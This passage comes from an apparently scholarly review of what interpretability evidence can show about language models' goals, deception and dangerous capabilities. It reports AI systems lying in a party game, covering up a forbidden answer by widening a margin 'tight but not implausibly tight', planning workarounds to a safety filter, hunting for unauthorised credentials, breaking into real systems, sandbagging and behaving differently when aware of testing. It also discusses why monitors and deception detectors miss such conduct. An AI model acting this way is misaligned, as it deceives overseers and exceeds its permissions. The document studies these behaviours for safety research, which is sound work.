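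In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) systematically tested whether a network's behaviour can have more than one explanation. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. In every case they found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, several algorithms that aligned with the same network, and several parts of the network that aligned with the same algorithm. Nobody can list all the candidates for a large language model, so researchers who find one explanation that passes their tests cannot count how many others would also pass.

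The result depends on how freely researchers may match variables to activations. They usually restrict themselves to directions and other linear combinations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the matching can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. Roughly, if an activation retains enough information to reconstruct the input, a sufficiently complex translation can carry out the algorithm itself, even if the network doesn't. We then learn nothing about the network when it passes the test, much as we learn little from a high label score that random networks can also achieve.

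Keeping to linear directions rules out the extreme case, but it assumes that models encode information linearly. It can also leave more than one account, since both programs for the adding network used only linear directions. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to limit complexity once researchers give up linearity. In practice, an account is more credible if it uses a simple matching, was fixed before the test, and predicts the effects of swaps on inputs unlike those used to find it. These criteria don't guarantee a unique account, but the choice matters little if all the accounts that pass agree on what the model will do in the situation of interest.

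### How claims compare with methods

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how often published claims go beyond the evidence. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and rated each twice on Pearl's three levels, once for the method and once for the wording. Under their codebook, training a classifier on activations is an associational method, while patching and ablation are interventional. Wording that says a component "mediates" a behaviour is also interventional, but "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" are counterfactual.

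Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%, 95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%) were worded at a higher level than their method. The gap was one level for 76 claims and two levels for 23. In a typical one-level case, a paper describes a patching experiment as finding "the circuit". The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space does not explain the gap.

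The precise figure deserves little weight. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main ratings under human supervision, and people checked 43 of the claims against the original papers. Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 with a fixed prompt, then rated all the claims again. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.66 for the method but only 0.56 for the wording and for the gap between the two, below the 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance as the threshold for substantial agreement. All seven gave the same rating to the wording of only 34.4% of claims. The models found a gap in anywhere from 34.4% to 65.6% of claims, and Claude Opus 4.5 found one in only 41.9% on its second attempt. The models may also have learned similar habits from the same literature.

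Many researchers use "encodes" to mean that information is decodable from an activation, which would make it an associational claim. The checklist at the end of Joshi and colleagues' paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association, but their codebook places "encodes" two levels higher. Interchange interventions are also classified inconsistently, as interventional in the codebook and counterfactual in the checklist. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers could take a claim, not whether its author meant the stronger reading or whether the finding is true. Understood that way, the study is decent evidence that the field's vocabulary is too loose for a reader to infer the method from the verb.

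### Can an intervention establish necessity?

Another of their recurring gaps is an ablation that a paper describes as showing a component to be necessary. Joshi and colleagues regard necessity as a counterfactual matter, which ordinary interventions can't settle. For a set of components $S$ and a particular prompt $x_0$, they write the claim as

$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0),$$

meaning that the output on this prompt would have been different without $S$. Following Pearl, they say that answering such a question takes three steps. The researcher infers from the observed run whatever unrecorded circumstances helped to produce it, then makes the change, and then works out the result with those circumstances held fixed. In their view, patching carries out only the second step and lacks the model of the system that the others require.

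This is an obstacle in medicine, because nobody can go back and withhold a drug from a patient who took it and recovered. Researchers can do the equivalent with a neural network, because the same weights and prompt give the same next-token probabilities, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. If the network picks tokens at random, researchers can reuse the random numbers. No unrecorded circumstances are then left to infer, and running $x_0$ again with $h_S$ set to zero yields exactly the left-hand side of the formula. The objection therefore seems to succeed for the claim as Joshi and colleagues state it, since one ablation on one prompt settles it. They leave some room for this by listing as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in language models.

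Their caution is more justified for the usual sense of "necessary". The formula specifies zero ablation, but mean ablation might leave the output unchanged, so the researcher has to decide which edit counts as the absence of $S$. The researcher also has to choose between the total and the direct effect. Replaying the run can answer each version of the question, but it doesn't show which version is the right one. Each answer covers only $x_0$, so a general claim still depends on how well the tested prompts represent the rest.

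Someone investigating a false progress report wants to know whether the model would have written it had it not been trying to deceive. The experiment shows what the model would have written with the activation of a feature labeled "deception" set to zero. This answers the investigator's question only if the feature carries the intention to deceive, carries nothing else that matters, and no other feature can take its place. Replaying the run doesn't establish any of these conditions. A replay may not even be possible if the model was dealing with people or websites, because a different message from the model could have drawn different replies.

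### Matching the evidence to the claim

Lamsiyah and colleagues sort the evidence about SAE features by the claim it is meant to support. The table gives a shortened version of their criteria.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits the feature | Selected examples that activate it | Correct predictions of when it is active and silent on unseen text | Difficult negative examples and counterexamples; the description excludes similar features |
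| The feature predicts or diagnoses something | A correlation in the training data | Good predictions on new data, compared with a relevant baseline | Success on other kinds of data, well-calibrated probabilities, equal information for rival methods, and checks for confounding and leaked answers |
| The feature has a role in the mechanism | It is active at the same time, or behaviour changes in a test without proper controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Inputs that change only the relevant meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other pathways or of links within the circuit |
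| The feature can control a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with a check on other abilities | Equally well-tuned rival methods, and tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

Each row needs its own evidence. Strong evidence for a description provides only a hypothesis to test for the third row, and a direction can be excellent for controlling the model even when there is hardly any evidence that the model uses it.

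The step from moderate to stronger evidence matters most in the third row. The diagonal in the toy network reaches the moderate level because a targeted intervention has exactly the predicted effect. Only a test of other pathways, such as patching $a$ and $b$ in full or removing $c$ from the Paris run, reveals the problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* requires four results before accepting a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. The diagonal would still pass the ablation test. Removing its component from the Paris activation leaves $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$, and the output falls to 0. But this edit, like the patch, works by pushing $b$ to a value it never normally takes. Setting both $a$ and $b$ to zero leaves the answer at "France", so the network doesn't need either of them.

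Munigety's name features, by contrast, would fail the ablation test, although they did influence the answer. A feature that fails may be irrelevant, or other features may compensate when it is removed. Researchers again need joint ablations and measurements of direct effects to tell which.

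## Evidence for claims about a model's goals

Suppose a coding model ends every progress report with "all tests passed", whether or not they did. This may be a habit learned from training data, where reports usually end that way, or the model may be trying to win the user's approval. Both explanations predict the same sentence as long as circumstances stay the same. But if the user says that only reports listing at least one failure will win approval, a model acting from habit will still write "all tests passed", while one seeking approval will start listing failures and may invent them.

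To say that a model has a goal is to say that it would adjust its behaviour to bring about some outcome across varied circumstances. This includes situations nobody has observed, so the claim goes well beyond what a single report or activation can show.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) similarly hold that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. Beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so knowing two of them often lets us guess the third. With animals, we can usually assume hunger or fear and infer beliefs from actions. With language models, both beliefs and desires are uncertain. A model that wrongly reports success may want approval and know that the tests failed, or it may want to be accurate and have misread the log.

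### Four readings of one label

If a feature labeled "deception" is active while a model writes a progress report, the activation has at least four possible explanations. The text may be about deception, the model may be detecting someone else's lie, it may be writing as a character who lies, or it may be planning to mislead the user. Researchers can test each explanation with a pair of texts that differ in one respect.

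| Reading | Feature should be active | Feature should be inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of deception | A correct answer about the law on fraud | A correct answer about the law on inheritance |
| Another's lie | An accurate summary of an engineer's note, "all tests passed", beside a log of failures | The same summary and note beside a log of passes |
| A role | The lines of a lying character in a play that the user requested | The same lines in a plot that makes them true |
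| The model's own plan | The model tells the user that the tests passed after seeing them fail | The model says the same after seeing a forged log of passes |

In every pair except the one on law, the model writes the same words on both sides, so a feature that only tracks vocabulary will not separate the two sides. A feature that separates only one pair supports the reading in that row. If it separates all the pairs about false statements, it probably represents falsehood in general, and an investigator can't use it alone to tell who is lying.

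The pair for the model's own plan shows only that the model knowingly wrote something false. To find out whether the falsehood serves a purpose, researchers also need to vary whether it could deceive the user. If the user has already seen the log of failures, a model that lies to win approval has little reason to write the false sentence, while a model with a trained reflex will probably still write it.

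A role may be hard to separate from the model's own conduct. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for features in Gemma-3-4B that make it behave more like its default assistant when amplified, for example by offering help or commenting on a story instead of telling it. These features stayed partly active when the model played an assigned persona. In the two later layers studied, none stayed active when it wrote about story characters, though there were only a handful of them. A persona therefore seems to share more with the assistant than a story character does. The assistant also sometimes switched to an immersive, theatrical mode when a user expressed strong emotion, without being assigned a role.

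### Lies without active "deception" features

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether features with labels about deception are active when models lie. They gave models an invented transcript of a party game with secret teams. The model is the hidden leader of one team, and the other players demand to know which team it is on. Lying is against the rules but carries no effective penalty, and a model that tells the truth will probably lose the game.

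All 38 models lied at least once. This is a weak measure because the researchers ran between 2 and 30 trials per model. A model that lies 10% of the time has a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 trials.

The researchers then examined features from public SAEs for a Gemma model. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, they turned up or down more than 100 features related to deception, and none of these changes stopped the model from lying. With the same tool, they could stop the model from mentioning bananas by turning down a feature for bananas.

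If the inactive features represent deception as a topic, their inactivity is roughly what we should expect. A player who falsely says "I am a Liberal" is lying, but the sentence isn't about lying or misinformation in the news. The failure of steering also fits this reading, although other features might have compensated for the ones the researchers suppressed. These results are preliminary and come from few trials, but they are enough to show that an inactive "deception" feature doesn't guarantee that the model is being honest.

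In a second experiment, on insider trading, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and compared average activations across 149 prompts. Responses that made the illegal trade formed a visibly different group from refusals. But the features that differed most included "quantity fields in structured data" and "trade execution code patterns", so the method may have separated responses by whether they placed an order.

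Steering was more successful in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026). Transcoders are similar to SAEs, but they learn to reproduce what a layer computes rather than to reconstruct its activations. The researchers told Qwen3-4B a secret word, instructed it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. When they suppressed ten features linked to concealment, the model revealed the word in every case where it had withheld it before. Amplifying the features made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also reveal it in half of the cases where it had withheld it.

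Lim and colleagues count withholding the word as deception, but the model was following an instruction to keep a secret. They also picked features partly because steering with them had changed the answer, and took their control features from the rest of the same list. The experiment is therefore evidence that these features help control whether the model keeps a secret when told to. It isn't evidence about whether the model would conceal anything for a purpose of its own.

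### The shortage of trustworthy test cases

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack such examples for the kind of deception that matters most, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They identify three difficulties.

An animal can mislead without intending to. A stick insect does so through its body shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner believes. One way to find out is to see whether it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical. The same question arises for a model that researchers rewarded for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalised for mentioning nationality.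 It learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have planned this, or it may only have acquired a tendency to write harshly about some nationalities.

Many tests also ask the model to play a part. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as an agent guarding a facility under the White House, who has a security breach to hide from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its own posture and gaze. When researchers asked it who would likely write the MASK prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. A false statement in such a scene may mislead a character without being an attempt to mislead the user.

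The remaining difficulty is that a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, although it readily dropped the MASK roles when told to stop. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemini had come to believe the instruction, in which case its answer was wrong but not a lie.

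Smith and colleagues consider several possible replies. Some researchers study lying instead, meaning any statement that the model believes to be false. They don't have to establish the model's purpose, but they still have to establish what it believes. Researchers can also use cases in which the model writes out its intention to deceive before acting. These are usually clear, but a detector trained on them may learn to recognise the written plan and miss a model that doesn't write one. Training a false belief into a model seems more controlled, but researchers still have to check that the model holds the belief. Cases from ordinary use involve real actions, which can contradict what a model says, but they have more possible explanations.

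The last reply is that a detector trained on simple lies may still work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues agree that it might, but object that nobody can currently show that it does, and a company would want that evidence before halting a deployment because of an alarm. I find this convincing as a limit on what anyone can claim for a detector, but it leaves room for partial tests. Researchers who can't observe a belief can still change the circumstances that should strengthen or weaken it, and check whether their measurement changes in the expected direction.

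### Behaving well because it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. It is easier to study than deception because researchers can make a scenario look more or less like a test. It is also relevant to a model's goals, since a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test might be pursuing other goals.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the finished model with a version from earlier in post-training. On scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, features labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities" were among those whose activity grew most. To test their causal role, the researchers suppressed 14 directions one at a time by steering the model the opposite way at every token. Ten were SAE features, and the other four were differences between the model's activations on paired sentences,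 such as one describing an AI in a test and one describing an AI in a conversation.

| Scenarios | Responses that mention a test | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, direction suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
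| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Honeypots are scenarios that give the model a chance to do something wrong while apparently unobserved. For most of the 14 directions, the rate of misaligned actions in honeypots was either zero or between 1% and 5%.

As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random SAE features of the same length. These features reduced talk of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions. This makes it unlikely that steering this strongly in just any direction causes misbehaviour, but ten is a small sample. If a quarter of all random features caused some misbehaviour, a sample of ten would still include none of them about one time in eighteen. The control also doesn't match the four directions from paired sentences, which had different lengths. The researchers chose the steering strengths to make effects as visible as possible without making the text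 incoherent.

In one scenario, an unsteered Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete incriminating files and never mentioned a test. After the researchers suppressed the direction that distinguishes testing from conversation, it deleted the files. Unspoken awareness of being tested may have contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also skipped the reasoning that usually comes before such an act, so the edit may just have made it less careful.

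The researchers also checked whether the features matter when nobody intervenes. They used four of the features to predict which of 1,000 responses from the earlier version were misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the predictions were slightly better than chance. The features explain a little of the natural variation, which makes it less likely that the steering results depend entirely on unnatural states.

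These results support the claim that representations related to tests and fiction influence how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves, but they don't show that it behaves well to pass tests. Anthropic notes that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. In longer simulated conversations, steering mostly made the model comply with harmful instructions, and it did not begin pursuing harmful aims unprompted. If the model had a hidden goal, its bad actions should not only become more frequent but also lead to a common outcome.

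Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a similar experiment on an early version of that model. Some of the control directions came from sentences unrelated to alignment, such as ones about a train arriving at or leaving a station. Suppressing evaluation awareness mainly increased cooperation with users' misuse and had little effect on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

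### Describing activations in sentences

SAE features have short labels, and "fake or suspicious content" could describe a test, a scam or a novel. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the dictionary of features with ordinary prose. Their method uses two copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives one activation $h$ and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and produces an estimate of $h$. Training makes the average squared error small:

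$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|h - R(V(h))\|_2^2\,\right],$$

where $V$ is the verbaliser and $R$ the reconstructor. The verbaliser earns a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes. For Claude models, the reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective doesn't reward true or even readable descriptions, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To start them off in plain English, the researchers first trained both on summaries by another Claude model, which had to imagine what a language model would be attending to at each point. They found little sign of a code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced reconstruction accuracy only slightly. The initial summaries may still influence the verbaliser's descriptions, including how readily they use words like "thinking" or "expecting" for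 a model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to check several findings. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. In another case, Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, and the description at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to replace the rabbit and its rhymes with a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The new rhyme appeared about half the time.

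The verbaliser's output also includes made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, it included the name of a chronicle that the text never mentions. False claims were common, and their rate stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were also more often true than those that did not. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to show whether a particular claim was true.

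These checks all test claims about the input text, which anyone can read. A description such as "trying to mislead the grader" is a claim about the model's processing, and the error rate for such claims is unknown. The verbaliser may also infer more than the activation contains. Because it is a language model, it could use traces of a suspicious situation to guess what an agent in that situation would be thinking.

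The researchers had no known answer to check evaluation awareness against, so they compared tests with ordinary use, steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. For each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens and counted it as showing awareness if any description mentioned a test. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions met this standard, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Steering moved the measure in the expected direction. More realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged, though some differences were small enough to be noise.

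This is good evidence that the descriptions track relative levels of evaluation awareness, but the percentages themselves mean little. One description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript, so a false-positive rate of only 0.1% per description would flag about 5% of transcripts if errors were independent. In a blackmail scenario, the measure also showed less awareness than the model had openly expressed.

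### Several tools on the same episode

Anthropic used SAE features, generated descriptions and steering together to study misconduct by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. As part of this work, it searched training transcripts for strong activity in features related to deception, unsafe behaviour and similar concepts. An automated filter discarded cases in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, which removed much of what the first three readings of a "deception" feature would cover.

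In one episode, the model had instructions not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote an overly broad search and saw the answer anyway. It submitted that value and widened the margin of error so the result would not look suspicious, writing that the margin should be "tight but not implausibly tight". Features related to avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active at this point, and the generated descriptions mentioned plausible deniability.

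The model's action and written reasoning are already strong evidence that it tried to mislead, because it chose the margin for its effect on the reader's beliefs. The internal evidence is consistent with this. Anthropic also infers that the original search was an accident, partly because no concerning features were active while the model wrote it. That inference is weaker because the features researchers would expect to be active were mostly inactive during the lies in the party game.

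Feature labels and generated descriptions can also suggest different intentions. When a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting, the model planned a way for the user to add it later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, but the generated descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. Someone with only the feature labels could easily have reported that the model knew its plan was wrong.

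In another episode, the model searched a computer's memory for credentials it had not been given, while a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Suppressing the feature made the model search less and attempt the task by ordinary means. Amplifying it also reduced the search, because the model declared the task unsafe and refused. The feature seems to help bring up the risky option and, when strong enough, to make the model object to it. Testing only suppression or only amplification would have given a misleading account of the feature's role.

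### Emotions or situations?

Anthropic also used *emotion vectors*, directions found by comparing activations on stories about characters who feel different emotions. To study destructive acts such as deleting files without permission, the researchers cut off real coding sessions just before the act and had the model continue each one many times. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia or traits such as "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. Without steering, destructive acts also tended to follow higher activity in the positive emotion vectors.

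Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, an outside commentary on the system card, questions whether these directions represent emotions. Desperate people in stories also have few options left, so a direction derived from such stories may track that situation, and the emotion only because the two occur together. Peiris points out that paranoia, an emotion, and perfectionism, a trait, both made the model more careful, perhaps because both move it into a context that calls for caution.

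The system card also describes a "desperation" vector that rose while the model repeatedly failed at a task and fell once it found a shortcut, even an illegitimate one. In one case, vectors for hope and satisfaction rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris thinks this better fits the view that the vectors represent the situation, since the model had achieved nothing. But people also feel satisfied when they wrongly believe they have succeeded, so the example is weak evidence either way.

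Measuring the emotion vectors during the cover-ups would be a more informative test. Anthropic reports the cover-ups only with SAE features and generated descriptions. If the vectors stayed flat while features for concealment were strongly active, a monitor based on emotions would miss some of the most worrying behaviour. Peiris takes the opposite result as support for the emotional account, but the support would be weak because, under both accounts, emotion vectors should be active whenever an emotion and a situation usually occur together. Neither account identifies an outcome that the model is pursuing, since calm or a narrowing of options could accompany almost any goal.

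### Looking for a goal that researchers trained in

Marks and colleagues (2025) avoided part of the test-case problem by giving a model a hidden objective, so that auditors would have something definite to find. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. The first stage of training used documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

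Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit a version of the model built on Claude Haiku 3.5. An agent could talk to the model and, depending on the experiment, use generated descriptions, SAE features or a search of the training data. The agent succeeded if it established that the model knew of its odd behaviours as documented biases of reward models. Agents with generated descriptions could do this without access to the training data. Typically, such an agent noticed chocolate in a recipe, applied the verbaliser and found a description that mentioned known biases of reward models.

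SAE features did not reliably help. They revealed individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. In earlier work, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. The simplest method, searching the training data, worked well when agents could search only the data from the first stage of training. They often looked up "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once. When they could also search the later data, they mostly searched there and did worse.

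There are two reasons for caution about the generated descriptions. First, the researchers extended an earlier grading scheme to credit evidence from model internals, and tuned it on 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand. Second, the verbaliser began as a copy of the model under audit, so its own weights contained knowledge of the Oxford study. When a description names the study, that information may come from the verbaliser rather than the activation. An auditor can use it either way as a clue to what the model has learned, but it is weaker evidence that the model was using that knowledge when it wrote the recipe.

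Even an audit that succeeds by this standard shows what the model knows, not that it has a goal. The model could know that reward models give chocolate higher scores and still add it out of trained habit. Researchers could tell these apart using the five biases left out of the second stage. A model with 47 separate habits would ignore those five, while a model that has the goal of scoring highly should exploit them too. Researchers could also tell the model that a new reward model penalises chocolate. If it then leaves chocolate out and still adds whatever else it expects to score well, that would be much better evidence of a goal than any description of its activations.

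### What interventions add

Interventions can help with such tests because they change how a model represents its circumstances without changing the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, in a prompt containing a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the generated descriptions at one token of that line, changed "rewarded" to "penalised", and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector.

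A model that was seeking the reward should change its answer in this way. But the user had asked for an odd number, so an edit that merely erased the information about the reward could have had the same effect. A stronger test would be to edit the description so that only multiples of four earn a reward, and see whether the model starts giving multiples of four. The behaviour also depended on details of the prompt and did not appear to replicate on Claude's public interface.

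Failing to find or control a feature for a goal doesn't show that the model lacks the goal. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often makes a certain kind of attack. An opponent can predict the attack and prepare for it, even though the program may have no component for it and may choose each move through a general search. Similarly, a language model could favour an outcome that no single feature represents.

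Researchers therefore need behavioural tests whatever the internal evidence suggests, and these tests must vary the circumstances enough to separate rival explanations. Two situations are enough to distinguish four explanations of why the model reports success after its tests have failed.

| Explanation | Admitting failure wins approval but brings more work | Admitting failure loses approval but ends the task |
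|---|---|---|
| Habit | Claims success | Claims success |
| Seeks approval | Admits failure | Claims success |
| Seeks to end the task | Claims success | Admits failure |
| Seeks to inform the user | Admits failure | Admits failure |

Testing only the first situation cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval from an honest one. Each explanation should also predict the model's behavior with other tasks, other users and other ways of misleading them, since the model may have learned a separate habit for each familiar case. The tests assume that the model is capable of understanding the choice and carrying out either option.

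These experiments also assume that the model believes the scenario. If it suspects a test, admitting failure may only show how it behaves when it thinks someone is checking. Researchers can measure evaluation awareness to help discard such trials, and use probes for reward hacking to find real sessions worth recreating. They can then test the remaining explanation with interventions. If the model seeks approval, reversing its representation of what the user approves of should reverse its choice in both situations. The same edit should have little effect when the choice does not affect approval.

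## Evidence for claims about dangerous capabilities

A model's goals are what it tries to do, and its capabilities are what it could achieve if it tried. Both matter for safety, because a malicious user can use a model's dangerous skills even if the model's own goals are harmless. Developers worry most about skills such as breaking into computer systems, helping someone make a biological weapon and automating AI research. An auditor might try to find such skills quickly by searching a catalogue of the model's features for "pathogens" or "exploits" (ways of taking advantage of a security flaw). How useful the search is depends on whether the auditor wants to show that a capability is present, that it is absent, or that a developer has removed it.

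### What a model could achieve if it tried

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an old idea about human abilities, that a person can do something if they would succeed when they tried. They identify the model with its weights and architecture, and treat the wording of the prompt, the method of picking tokens and any tools as background conditions. By their definition, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at that task.

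The word "attempt" excludes successes that happen for the wrong reason. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add. Harding and Sharadin propose changing the input to check whether the model is adding. If it is, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the user writes "plus" instead of "+". A model that has memorised the solutions to a set of hacking exercises would fail a similar check that altered the exercises.

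The definition also keeps refusals from counting as failures. Harding and Sharadin recommend running many tasks under several conditions, discarding the outputs that are not attempts, and calculating the success rate on the rest. If a model refuses 150 of 200 hacking tasks and solves 40 of the other 50, its raw score is 20%, but it succeeds on 80% of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of tasks, since these may be unusually easy. Testing a version of the model that rarely refuses reduces this problem. Anthropic based some of its analyses of Claude Mythos Preview's dangerous capabilities on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

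*Sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to deal with. Suppose a model can add but always gives an answer that is one too low. Its answers depend on the numbers and not on the phrasing, so they pass the check for an attempt at addition. Someone relying on that check alone would conclude that the model tries to add and can't. The definition still classifies this case correctly, because "adds, then subtracts one" explains the answers better than "tries to add". But a less regular pattern of errors would be hard to detect from behaviour alone. Harding and Sharadin accept that their behavioural check is not always adequate, and that finding out what an output is directed at may require intervening on a model's representations.

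A model's capabilities also differ from what a product built on it can do and from what users can do with its help. If a content filter blocks every harmful output, the model and filter together lack the dangerous capability, but the model still has it. A model might be unable to create malware by itself but still enable inexperienced programmers to create it.

This definition makes absence much harder to establish than presence, because a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under even one suitable set of conditions, and lacks it only if it fails under all of them. A model that regains an ability through further training is strictly a different model, since its weights have changed. But removing the ability offers little protection if anyone with a copy of the weights can do that training in an afternoon, so a claim of removal should include how much retraining the removal withstands.

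### Knowing the subject and doing the task

If a feature labelled "pathogens" passes every test of its label, this shows that the model distinguishes text about pathogens from other text. The model needs to do this to summarise a news report on measles, answer an exam question, or recognise and refuse a request for help with a weapon. Nearly every model trained on a broad sample of the internet will have such a feature, whether or not the model could help anyone make a pathogen. Finding the feature is therefore very weak evidence that the model has the dangerous capability.

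A feature labelled "exploits" does not show that a model can break into a system. To do that, the model has to find a flaw in unfamiliar software, write code that uses it, notice when the code fails and try something else. The passages that activate the feature do not test any of these steps. Ablation can show that the feature contributes to hacking, but only if the model succeeds at some hacking tasks without the ablation. Those successes already show that the model has the capability, so the ablation can only help to explain how the model does it.

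In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The models were taking part in cybersecurity tests without their usual cyber safeguards. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The incidents directly show that these models could break into at least some real systems. They do not show how the same models would fare against well-defended targets. Harding and Sharadin usually require reliable success to attribute a capability, but note that for some harmful capabilities we may be concerned if a model succeeds in any situation.

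For biological weapons, a demonstration of that kind would be unacceptable, so researchers use safer tasks that require similar skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The core tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

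The trial measured what novices can do with a model, which is closer to the worry than any score the model gets by itself. A model may give the right procedure in a test and still fail to explain it to someone who has never held a pipette. But so few people finished in either group that the result is imprecise. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI on the completion rate runs from a fall of about ten percentage points to a rise of about seven. A rise at the top of that range would double the rate. Participants with AI also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. So the trial is good evidence against a very large benefit to novices from the models of mid-2025, and weak evidence against a moderate one. It provides little evidence about people with laboratory training, and even less about the much stronger models that developers have released since.

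### Why an empty search proves little

An auditor might instead search the catalogue and find nothing about pathogens or exploits. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a search can fail because researchers looked in the wrong place in the model, or because the SAE's design, training data or encoder kept it from finding the feature.

An SAE can split a concept across several features, which is called *feature splitting*. For example, it might have no feature for exploits in general but separate features for flaws in web pages, memory management and password checks. An auditor who searches for "exploits" could miss all three, and one who finds only the web feature may conclude that the model does not represent the other two kinds of flaw.

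*Feature absorption* occurs when a specialised feature activates in place of a general one on some of the inputs the general feature should cover. It is harder to notice because the general feature exists and looks normal. Suppose a model's activations have two dimensions, one for pathogens in general and one for anthrax. The activation is $h = (1, 0)$ on text about other pathogens and $h = (1, 1)$ on text about anthrax. The table compares two dictionaries that both contain a pathogen feature $P$ with direction $(1, 0)$ and reconstruct every activation perfectly.

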